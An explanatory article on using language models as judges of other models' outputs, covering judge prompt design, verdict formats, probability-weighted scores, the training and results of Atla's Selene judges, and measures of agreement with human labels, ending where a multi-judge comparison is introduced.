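# LLM-as-a-judge: how language models are used to find errors in prompts and outputs, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

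## What a model-based grader is and what it is used for

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output against a stated criterion, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Companies and researchers use judges to check free text, such as a customer-support assistant's replies, document summaries, or the records an AI agent produces as it works, when there is too much for people to read.

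Teams often need a model-based grader when they change a prompt. Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant on a language model, and someone adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions (the prompt under test) asking for a warmer tone. The assistant answers several thousand customers a day. The team wants to know whether the new sentence has made any of those answers wrong, but it has time to read perhaps fifty. A sample of that size will more likely than not miss a fault that occurs in one answer in a hundred. A program that searches for fixed strings helps little, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams in this position as "flying blind", waiting for complaints, fixing each fault by hand and hoping that nothing else broke.

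### What goes into a judge and what comes out

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic arrangement as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the item under evaluation, C is all the material that comes with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has only x, C and what it learned in training.

According to the *Overview* from Atla, the company that builds the Selene family of judge models, every evaluation needs the user's request, the model's output and a criterion. For its small model, Atla advises writing the criterion as a rubric that describes what to evaluate, lists the possible scores and what each one means, and restricts the judge to those scores. A developer can also add the source material given to the graded model, a reference answer (a known good answer for comparison) and a few examples with known scores. Selene models first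 write a critique, which is a short explanation, and then give a score, which is the verdict.

Suppose the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, and the assistant replies that they have 60 days. The judge receives the request, the reply, the policy text and a criterion such as "the answer must agree with the returns policy". It should fail the reply and explain in its critique that the policy allows 30 days, not 60.

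Without the policy, the judge cannot determine from its input whether the answer is right. Some shops do allow 60 days, and the reply is polite, specific and complete. The judge can still assess how the answer reads or compare it with what shops usually do.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this matters. In one case, which closely resembles the shop's, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant with three retrieved passages replied that the passages did not settle the question. A judge that was given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, one of which included a price range per square foot, it flagged the reply.

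Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a larger set of human-labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective claims flagged and the share of error-free claims left alone, with 0.5 being chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for a better model did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

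This mistake is easy to make because standard judge templates, as Kumar and colleagues point out, have a place for the user's prompt and the answer, and sometimes for a rubric or a reference answer, but none for the system prompt and policy that the graded model was supposed to follow. A shop's returns policy may well be in that system prompt. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund conversation addresses this with a rubric line that requires the response to be based on the policy the assistant looked up. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

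A reference answer can help a judge grade questions it cannot answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, reasoning and finance questions. When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly, its agreement with human labels (where 1 is perfect) was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with a reference it had written, and 0.67 with one written by a person. The reference has to be correct, however. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 machine-written reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions for chatbots, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent.

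Even a judge given the right document may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped correct reference answers for incorrect ones and asked thirteen judges to grade by the reference supplied. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible substitutes, and to about 50% with substitutes drawn at random from other answers of the same type. The judges tended to reject answers that matched the reference but contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, but Qwen-3-30B, also from 2025, fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the science questions with random substitutes, so newer judges can still have this problem. A shop with an unusual returns window has reason to test for it, since an affected judge would mark the shop's correct answers as wrong.

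### Three forms of verdict

A judge can score an output on a scale. For the returns question, the scale might run from 0 (no conflict with the policy) through 1 (a vague or incomplete statement of it) to 2 (a wrong return window), and the 60-day answer should get a 2. A judge can also classify an output, usually with a yes or a no. If the question is "Does the answer agree with the policy?", the judge should answer no. It can also choose between two outputs, so if one reply gives 60 days and another gives 30, it should pick the second.

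Asking a judge to choose between two outputs is useful for comparing two prompts or two models, but it doesn't give an error rate. If one reply says 60 days and the other says 90, a judge that has to choose will name a winner even if both are wrong. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, let their judge declare a tie. They also note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Four versions of a prompt make six pairs, and ten make 45. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when a team replaces the judge model.

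Sources disagree on whether a judge should give scores or yes/no labels. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends a plain pass or fail, arguing that both models and people bunch numeric scores in the middle of the scale or inflate them to be polite. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the technical report on Atla's small judge, draws on more than 100 user interviews and reports a preference for scores because they can show degree. For example, a score can rate the severity of a hallucination (an invented statement) from 0 for none to 2 for severe. A yes/no label loses very little for a rule as definite as the 30-day limit. When some faults cost the shop far more than others, a short scale with a description of each level keeps information that the team will want.

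The larger risk is combining several criteria into one score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a single rating from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. The 60-day answer is clear and sounds helpful, so it might score quite well. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each dimension. Chrome for Developers does this in a worked example that grades company mottos. One judge passes "Lift big or be a loser" as a fit for the brand of a gym that wants an aggressive tone, and another checks whether the motto is toxic.

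### How a judge differs from other graders

A unit test is code that checks a fixed condition. It is fast and cheap, and it gives the same result every time. A test that searches for "30 days" would correctly fail the 60-day answer, but it would also fail "thirty days" and pass "we have extended our 30 days to 60". Anthropic reports a similar fault in a research benchmark, where the check rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". Code is still better when the condition is exact. If the assistant tells a customer that a refund has gone through, a query to the shop's database will show whether it has, while a judge that reads the conversation has only the assistant's statement to go on. Anthropic recommends code-based graders where possible and model-based ones where necessary.

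Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, developed for translation and summarisation, count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "You can return it within 30 days of delivery", an answer that changes 30 to 60 is wrong but still matches eight of the nine words. The correct answer "After the parcel arrives, customers have thirty days to send it back" shares only "days" and "it", so it would score much lower.

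A reward model is more like a judge, since it also grades another model's output, but it typically returns only a number, often an estimate of how much people would like the response, and its criterion comes from its training data. To switch from "agrees with the policy" to "is polite", a team would have to retrain a reward model, but with a judge it only has to rewrite the criterion. Their uses overlap, because developers also use judges' verdicts as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, as You and colleagues note.

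Researchers still use human graders as the standard for checking a judge, though people are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. Krumdick and colleagues gave each response, along with a correct solution, to three analysts with degrees in finance. All three gave the same label in 54% of cases. In another 13% they reached no consensus or settled on "not sure", and the researchers dropped those items. Atla's *Intro to evals* recommends judges over the alternatives but still calls human oversight and validation crucial.

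### The terms for a judge's errors

A judge can make a mistake by passing a faulty answer or flagging a sound one. In the shop's case, an answer is faulty if it contradicts the returns policy.

*Sensitivity*, which some papers call recall, is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes, so a judge with low specificity raises many false alarms. Both figures are needed to assess a judge, because one that passes every answer has perfect specificity but zero sensitivity.

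*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, which is what an employee notices when reviewing them. The *base rate* is the share of all answers that are faulty, flagged or not. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. If faults are rare, even a judge that rarely flags sound answers can produce a pile made up mostly of sound answers, because they so greatly outnumber the faulty ones.

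Which case counts as positive varies between papers, and this changes what sensitivity and specificity mean. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. When a fault is the positive case, that share is the specificity.

### What teams use judges for

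Atla's documentation for Selene lists four uses, including choosing a model, improving prompts and fine-tuning. To choose a model, the shop could put the same thousand customer questions to two candidates and compare the verdicts. For improving prompts, the critiques help as much as the scores, because if several critiques mention the return window, the team knows which instruction to rewrite. For fine-tuning, which is further training of the team's own model, a judge can sort good examples from bad.

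The fourth use is as a guardrail, which blocks a poor answer before the customer sees it, so each verdict matters. A grader with low sensitivity lets wrong answers through, and one with low specificity delays customers whose answers were fine. Atla also suggests using the grader's critique to generate a better answer immediately.

Revising an answer based on a judge's feedback can make it worse if the judge lacks the relevant material. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback and measured the share of the user's constraints that the answers met. When the judge could not see the task, the share fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without feedback, the share reached 87%. This is an extreme test, because a deployed judge normally sees at least the customer's question. But answers also got worse on question answering, where the judge saw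 the question and lacked only the source.

### From chatbot answers to agent transcripts

Several groups had already tried using models as graders when Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study in 2023. They used 80 two-part questions, and their GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Other researchers then added explicit rubrics, and some trained models specifically for grading, as Atla did with Selene Mini in January 2025. Many systems now work as agents, which call tools and take actions over many steps, and the judge reads the transcript, the record of everything the agent did. Y Combinator's *Atla*, a profile of the company by one of its investors, describes a product that goes through agent runs step by step, marks the errors and groups those that recur. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) tells the judge to analyze a whole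 transcript and then answer TRUE or FALSE. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses records of computer use that can run to hundreds of steps, and for every step the judge has to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing and decide whether it made progress. The newest designs, which You and colleagues call Agent-as-a-Judge, gather evidence before they decide, by opening files, rerunning code or looking up a source. Given the 60-day answer without the policy, such a judge could look the policy up.

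## How a judge reaches a verdict, and how Selene was trained

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, based on all the text so far. A judge produces its verdict in the same way. If it gives an answer a 2, "2" was a likely continuation of its prompt and whatever it had already written. A team can change the verdict by rewriting the prompt, or by training the model so that the same prompt leads to different text. Atla used the second method for Selene.

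### The parts of a judge prompt

A short prompt for the shop's returns question might look like this:

```
You are checking answers that a shop's support assistant gave.

Criterion: the answer must agree with the returns policy below.
Do not grade tone, length or style.

Scale:
0 = no conflict with the policy
1 = a vague or incomplete statement of the policy
2 = contradicts the policy, for example with a wrong return window

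Policy: Customers can return items within 30 days of delivery.
Question: How long do I have to return these shoes?
Answer to grade: You have 60 days to return them.

First compare the answer with the policy in one or two sentences.
Then write the score on its own line, in exactly this form:
Result: (0, 1 or 2)
```

The first line gives the judge its role, mainly so that the model treats the customer's question as material to grade and doesn't try to answer it. The criterion is narrow so that a polite tone doesn't affect the score. Atla's training template, printed in *Atla Selene Mini*, has a similar instruction to keep to the rubric and avoid any general evaluation.

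The scale's written descriptions of each level are often called anchors. Without them, a 1 could mean a small mistake or a serious one. Writing anchors also helps the team find cases it hasn't decided how to grade. Suppose a reply correctly says 30 days but adds that the shoes must be unworn, which the policy doesn't mention. That reply doesn't clearly fit any of the three levels, and the team should decide where it goes before grading thousands of answers.

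The policy, the question and the answer are the evidence. Kumar and colleagues' judges did little better than chance without such a source.

The prompt requires the critique before the verdict because the critique can affect the score only if the model writes it first. The words "the policy allows 30 days, not 60" are then already in the text when the model computes the probabilities for the score.

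A longer critique doesn't always help. *SLMJury* (2026) compared verdicts written within ten tokens with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, using judges that could work both ways. The quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoning was better for 8 of 13 on general tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A team with a few hundred human labels can use them to check which method makes its own judge more accurate.

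In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) paired general models with five types of judge prompt and found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model. A team that replaces its judge model should therefore retest its prompt.

### When a program cannot read the verdict

The last lines of the prompt specify the output format so that a program can find the score. Parsing fails when the program can't find "Result:" followed by a number. The judge may have written "I would give this a 2" or "Result: 1–2", or reached its length limit before finishing the critique.

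Biskupski and Kleber tested whether 37 models could give verdicts in a required format, ignoring whether the verdicts were right. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could put a verdict in double brackets or include an object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, somewhere in their output. Only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else. The researchers dropped seven models from the rest of the study because they failed to produce valid JSON in at least 90% of responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, sometimes left out a closing bracket, so the researchers wrote a more tolerant parser to keep it in the study.

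Studies that use current models as judges still need a rule for unreadable verdicts. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), whose judges include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, asks the judge once more if a verdict is unreadable and counts a second unreadable verdict as negative. A further analysis leaves those cases out to check whether the rule changed the result.

The way a team counts unreadable verdicts can change the result substantially when faults are rare. Suppose the shop's judge grades 1,000 answers, flags 40 and returns 30 verdicts that the program can't read. The share of flagged answers is 4.1% if the team drops the 30, 4.0% if it counts them as sound and 7.0% if it counts them as faulty. Dropping them is safe only if they are a random sample, and they may not be. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the first 15 failed requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash involved nine software issues,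 and seven of them still failed after ten more attempts. If the shop's judge tends to fail on long, complicated conversations, the answers without readable verdicts may have a higher share of faults than the rest.

### Reading a score from token probabilities

The printed score leaves out some of what the model computed. Suppose the judge grades two answers. One says "60 days" and the other says "a month or two". At the point where the score goes, the model assigns these probabilities:

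| Answer | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | Printed score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.88 |
| "a month or two" | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 2 | 1.38 |

If the judge always prints the likeliest score, both answers get a 2. The probability-weighted score keeps the difference. It multiplies each possible score r by its probability P(r) and adds up the results:

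score = Σ r × P(r)

For the first answer this is 0 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.90 = 1.88. If some of the probability went to tokens outside the scale, such as the word "two", the team first divides the three probabilities by their sum so they add up to 1.

For a yes/no judge that answers 1 for "faulty" and 0 for "sound", the weighted score is the probability of "faulty", so the team can choose its own cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 will catch at least as many faulty answers but will usually flag more sound ones too, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down.

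The weighted score can hide the judge's uncertainty. An answer with half its probability on 0 and half on 2 gets a 1.0, the same score as an answer with all its probability on 1. The sum also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, which may not match how much the faults matter to the shop. The team also has to check the probabilities against human labels, because a judge that gives P(2) = 0.90 may not be right nine times in ten.

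Writing a critique first also changes the probabilities. Once the judge has written that the answer contradicts the policy, it may put nearly all the probability on 2, even if another run would have produced a different critique. To capture that uncertainty, the team has to run the judge several times and average the results. The method also needs a model whose token probabilities are available. If they aren't, a team can ask the judge to write a probability along with its verdict, as one judge prompt in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* does, but that number is also generated text and needs its own check.

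### How Atla trained Selene Mini

Atla started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that could already follow instructions and act as a judge if prompted. *Atla Selene Mini* describes how the company trained it to specialize in judging.

Atla first collected 16 public datasets, with 577,000 items in total, covering scores, classes and choices between two answers. It used only datasets published after 2023, reasoning that older machine-written data came from weaker models. It removed duplicates and left out test sections, then placed each item in a judge prompt much like the one above.

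These datasets supplied correct verdicts, but Atla also wanted examples of bad judging, so it gave every item a wrong verdict as well. For a yes/no item or a choice between two answers, the wrong verdict was the opposite of the correct one. For a score from 1 to 5, it was at least two points away, so an item with a correct score of 2 received a 4 or a 5. Atla then had a language model write a short critique supporting each verdict, right or wrong.

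In one training example, a novelist asks for a funny author's note and gets a flat one with no jokes. The critique for the correct score of 1 points out that the note has no humour or anecdotes, while the critique for the wrong score of 3 praises its light-hearted tone. Both critiques are fluent, so the judge can't learn to tell them apart by how well they read.

Atla then ran four of its largest datasets through ArmoRM, an existing reward model, and removed the items that scored below a threshold. In trial runs, this filtering helped a lot with some datasets and little with others. Atla also used a prompted model to check whether each critique matched its verdict. The two disagreed in 23.7% of the deliberately wrong evaluations, perhaps because it is hard to write a good case for a wrong answer. Atla removed the 0.8% of correct evaluations in which they disagreed. In the finished model,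 critique and verdict disagreed in about 0.1% of 3,000 test evaluations.

In 70% of the training pairs, the right and wrong versions each had a critique and a verdict. The other 30% had no critiques, so the two versions differed only in their verdicts.

Training then adjusted the model to reduce this quantity, the loss:

L = L_DPO((qᶜ, jᶜ), (qʳ, jʳ) | x′) + α × L_NLL(qᶜ, jᶜ | x′)

Here x′ is the judge's prompt, including the item to grade. The letter q stands for a critique and j for a verdict. The superscript c marks the "chosen" (correct) evaluation, and r marks the "rejected" one. The number α sets the weight of the second term, and Atla settled on 1.

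The first term comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of texts when one is known to be better. In its standard form it is

L_DPO = −log σ(β × M), with M = log(P(c) / P₀(c)) − log(P(r) / P₀(r))

P(c) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole chosen evaluation, and P₀(c) is the probability that the original model assigned to it. P(r) and P₀(r) are the same probabilities for the rejected evaluation. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly the margin M affects the loss. The loss falls as M grows, which happens when the chosen evaluation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

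DPO alone can make the correct evaluation less likely, because M depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected evaluations. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen evaluation and cuts that of the rejected one to a hundredth. M rises from 0 to log 50, or about 3.9, so the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to write the correct evaluation. The second term, the negative log-likelihood −log P(c), counteracts this because it rises whenever the correct evaluation becomes less likely. Atla applied this term only to chosen evaluations, because applying it to rejected ones would make them more likely.

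The final training run took 16 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Most of the work had gone into preparing the data.

### Selene Mini's results

*Atla Selene Mini* tests the model on 11 benchmarks that the model was not trained on. It measures performance by Pearson correlation with the correct scores on the three scoring benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect linear match, and by accuracy on the six benchmarks with pairs and the two with classes. The task average gives the three kinds of task equal weight. The averages below for each kind of task are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

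| Judge | Scoring | Pairs | Classes | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene Mini (8B) | 0.648 | 0.775 | 0.847 | 0.756 |
| SFR-Judge (8B) | 0.607 | 0.787 | 0.854 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (base model) | 0.468 | 0.688 | 0.825 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.765 | 0.855 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.702 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.782 |

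Training clearly improved the base model, mostly in scoring. The evidence that Selene Mini beats rival small judges is much weaker. It leads SFR-Judge, a Salesforce model built on the same Llama base, by 0.007 overall, and Atla took SFR-Judge's results from earlier publications instead of rerunning it. SFR-Judge does better at both comparing pairs and classification, so Selene Mini's overall lead comes entirely from scoring.

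Selene Mini came first among the small judges on only three of the 11 benchmarks. On a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two long answers to a question, it scored 0.688, below its base model's 0.730. Training can make a judge worse at some tasks even as its average score rises. The two larger general models at the bottom of the table beat Selene Mini overall without any training as judges.

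Atla then compared Selene Mini with its base model on two sets of expert labels. The medical set, CRAFT-MD, consists of conversations between a model acting as a doctor and another acting as a patient. Selene Mini agreed with the medical experts on 74% of the questions, compared with 64% for the base model. It did well at spotting medical terminology in the patient's words (92%) but only moderately at deciding whether the conversation was enough to settle on a likely diagnosis (62%). The launch post, *Selene 1 Mini* (Sashank, 2025), gives an example of the diagnosis task in which GPT-4o mini wrongly accepts that a diagnosis is possible and Selene Mini correctly does not.

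On FinanceBench, a set of questions about listed companies, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 71.7%. About half of the answers in the test contain invented content, so random guessing would score about 50%. Selene Mini still misjudged more than a quarter of the answers. Atla reports no other judge's results on either dataset, so we can tell that training helped, but not whether Selene Mini was the best choice for medicine or finance.

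The report also cites Judge Arena, a website where visitors compared two judges' evaluations and voted for one. An early version of Selene Mini ranked first out of 26 in January 2025, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Atla had built the site itself and called the ranking preliminary. The votes also measure which evaluation people prefer, so a well-written critique can win votes for a wrong verdict.

### Selene 1 and an outside test

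A month later Atla released Selene 1, with 70 billion parameters. According to Atla's model card, it used the same recipe on a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Atla's *Frontier AI needs frontier evaluators. Meet Selene* (2025) called it the best model on the market for evaluation and reported a higher average on the same 11 benchmarks than OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

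That claim dates from February 2025, and the models it names are now several generations old. The test may also have put some of them at a disadvantage, because Atla limited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to 2,048 tokens per evaluation. On FLASK, a benchmark with detailed rubrics, Selene 1 reached a correlation of about 0.71 with human scores. Its base model had already reached 0.687 in Atla's earlier tests, so training added little on this benchmark.

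The launch post also reports a test that matters more to a team writing its own rubrics. Selene 1 gave fewer high scores when Atla reworded the FLASK rubric to be harsher, and its grades reversed when Atla reversed the scale so that failures earned high scores. In both cases, the model still distinguished good answers from bad ones about as well as before.

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) independently tested both Selene models at Carnegie Mellon University. They asked 13 judges to predict which of two code suggestions a real developer had preferred. They ran each pair in both orders and calculated one accuracy figure only from pairs where the judge gave the same answer both times. By that measure, Selene 1 correctly predicted 67.4% of choices in programming chats, the highest of any judge. It scored 62.0% on code completion,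 where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.1%, and 54.4% on edits to existing code. Selene Mini scored a few points lower on all three.

When all pairs count, Selene 1's accuracy in programming chats falls to 24.4%, compared with 57.6% for GPT-5 mini. Mittal and colleagues attribute much of this gap to verdicts that depended on which answer came first. A team could judge each pair in both orders and discard the pairs where the verdict changes, but with Selene 1 it would lose a large share of its data.

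These results cover code preferences, which are partly a matter of taste, so they are weak evidence of how well a judge can check an answer against a returns policy. They do show that a high benchmark average didn't carry over to judging code preferences. The researchers also found that, across all 13 judges, the trained ones did not reliably beat general models.

### What became of Atla

Maurice Burger and Roman Engeler founded Atla in London in 2023. *Building safe AI systems*, a page by Creandum, one of Atla's investors, describes the original plan as guardrails for high-stakes fields such as law. The Selene models followed in early 2025. That April, Atla announced on its blog a connector that let other AI tools call the judges, a study of why agents fail, and paid access to Selene Mini.

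The company then turned to its tool for agent runs, which found errors and suggested fixes. Its founders now presented Selene as past experience. By then, developers had downloaded the Selene models more than 60,000 times, according to Y Combinator. Atla's researchers also published Counsel, a dataset for testing judges on agent tasks.

Y Combinator's *Jobs at Atla* now lists the company as inactive, without a date or reason. Atla has archived the Python library for its paid service, which usually means nobody maintains it any more. The models are still free to download, and researchers still use them. In August 2026, *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) included Selene Mini in a pool of seven judges.

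A team using Selene today would have to run it on its own machines, without support or updates. This helps with measurement, because the judge won't change between tests of two versions of a prompt unless the team changes it.

### Trained judges against prompted general models

Many groups besides Atla have trained judges, and most report a clear gain over the model they started from. Several newer projects use reinforcement learning. The judge writes its own critiques, rather than learning from prepared ones as Atla's model did, and is rewarded when its verdict is right.

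In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with 22,000 pairs of answers and no human labels. To get a worse answer for a pair, they had a model distort the user's request and answer the distorted version. The judge earned an extra reward only if it chose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0%, up from 48.6% for its base model. Two general reasoning models scored higher, o1-mini at 64.2% and DeepSeek R1 at 68.9%.

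RM-R1 did better against general-purpose models. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their models first on reasoning written by stronger models, then with reinforcement learning. For a mathematics or coding question, the judge solves the problem before it evaluates the two answers. For a conversation, it first writes a rubric. Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for GPT-4o.

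A judge that does well on the benchmark in its own paper may not do well on others, and JudgeLRM is a clear example. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that gave most weight to ranking two answers correctly and took points away for a broken output format. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.1, compared with 72.5 for DeepSeek R1. But it averaged only 64.3% in the RM-R1 comparison. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that JudgeLRM did slightly worse than plain Qwen2.5-7B on three of four benchmarks, including JudgeBench, where it scored 55.8% and the original model scored 57.7%.

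Prometheus 2, an earlier judge that many papers use for comparison, has a similar record. Its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 0.520 across tasks in Atla's results, well below the 0.660 of an untrained Llama 3.1 8B. Biskupski and Kleber found that it gave unexpected results with any prompt except the one its developers supplied, which is a serious limitation for a shop that wants to write its own criteria.

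General models have since improved a great deal. Qian and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge beat every other model in their comparison and reached 77.9% on JudgeBench in its best version, but the general models it was compared with dated from 2024 and early 2025. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives two JudgeBench figures for each of several newer general models. The lower figure is 80.5% for Kimi-K3 and 87.0% for Qwen 3.6-27B. The two papers may not have used the same pairs or scoring rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Small general models can also do well on easier material. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and no training as a judge, gave the correct verdict in 89.6% of cases across eight datasets.

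Some recent evidence still favours training a model to judge. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with PandaLM's human labels 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general model nine times as large. The paper compares the judge only with open models, none of them among the newest.

The case for training a judge is strongest when the task is narrow and has plenty of labels. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) looked at one such task, deciding whether a source article supports a summary. A model trained on human labels for that kind of summary beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when the general models were allowed to reason at length. The task is similar to checking an answer against a returns policy.

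So the shop should probably start with a current general model and a prompt like the one above. If it later has people label answers to test that judge, it can use some of the labelled answers for training and keep the rest for testing. Qian and colleagues used 200 to 500 labelled examples per benchmark to adapt a judge they had already trained, and its accuracy rose by 1 to 3.5 percentage points.

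## How closely judges agree with people

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on the same items, a process they call meta-evaluation. In the best-known result, from 2023, a GPT-4 judge agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Newer studies report anything from almost no agreement to 0.8 and above on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result depends on the judge, but also on how the researchers calculate agreement, what they do with ties and whose labels they use.

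### Four measures of agreement

Suppose an employee who knows the shop's returns policy labels 200 of the assistant's answers, and the judge grades the same 200.

| | Judge: faulty | Judge: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee: faulty | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Employee: sound | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers on which the two give the same verdict, here (60 + 110) / 200 = 0.85. Many papers call it exact match or accuracy.

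Two graders would sometimes agree even if they labelled at random. The employee calls 40% of the answers faulty and the judge calls 35% faulty. At those rates, chance alone would make both say "faulty" 14% of the time (0.40 × 0.35) and both say "sound" 39% of the time (0.60 × 0.65), for a total of 0.53. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement and p_e is chance agreement. For the shop, kappa is (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

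The same raw agreement can give different kappas, because p_e, the agreement expected by chance, depends on how many verdicts there are and how often each occurs. With two equally common verdicts, p_e is 1/2 and a raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common verdicts, p_e is 1/3 and the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. If nearly every answer is sound, p_e is high, and kappa can be low even for a judge that is seldom wrong.

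On a scale from 0 to 2, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 0 and 2. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. The quadratic version uses the square of the distance between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance, but it works with more than two graders and several kinds of scale. It is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. With two graders and unordered labels, it is very close to kappa. It falls below kappa when the two graders use the labels at different rates, because D_e is based on their pooled labels.

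For numeric scores, many studies report a *correlation*, usually Pearson's, as Atla did for Selene Mini. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the employee has a perfect correlation of 1 but a raw agreement of 0. Correlation therefore suits a team that wants to rank answers from worst to best, but the team can't use it to check whether the judge gives the right number of 2s.

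### Where the 80% figure comes from

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. They then calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person and how often two randomly chosen people agreed with each other.

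| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First question, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up question, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up question, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The famous figure excludes ties, meaning every comparison in which either side saw no clear winner. These make up more than a third of the total. On the first question, excluding them reduces the number of comparisons between GPT-4 and a person from 1,343 to 859. GPT-4 and people also agreed poorly about ties. When at least one of them called a tie, both did so only about a third of the time. For two people, the share was a little over a quarter.

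With ties left out, agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was much better. A team comparing two versions of the same prompt will mostly be comparing outputs of similar quality, so it should expect agreement closer to 70%.

When people disagreed with GPT-4's choice, the researchers showed them its reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of those willing to change had probably missed something, but a fluent critique may have swayed others, and we can't tell from the study how many were in each group.

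### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest recent comparison comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 general models, in a study that also covered bias and repeatability. They used MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as the better one. Where they could, they turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may understate what some of these judges can do. Five of the 21 show the pattern:

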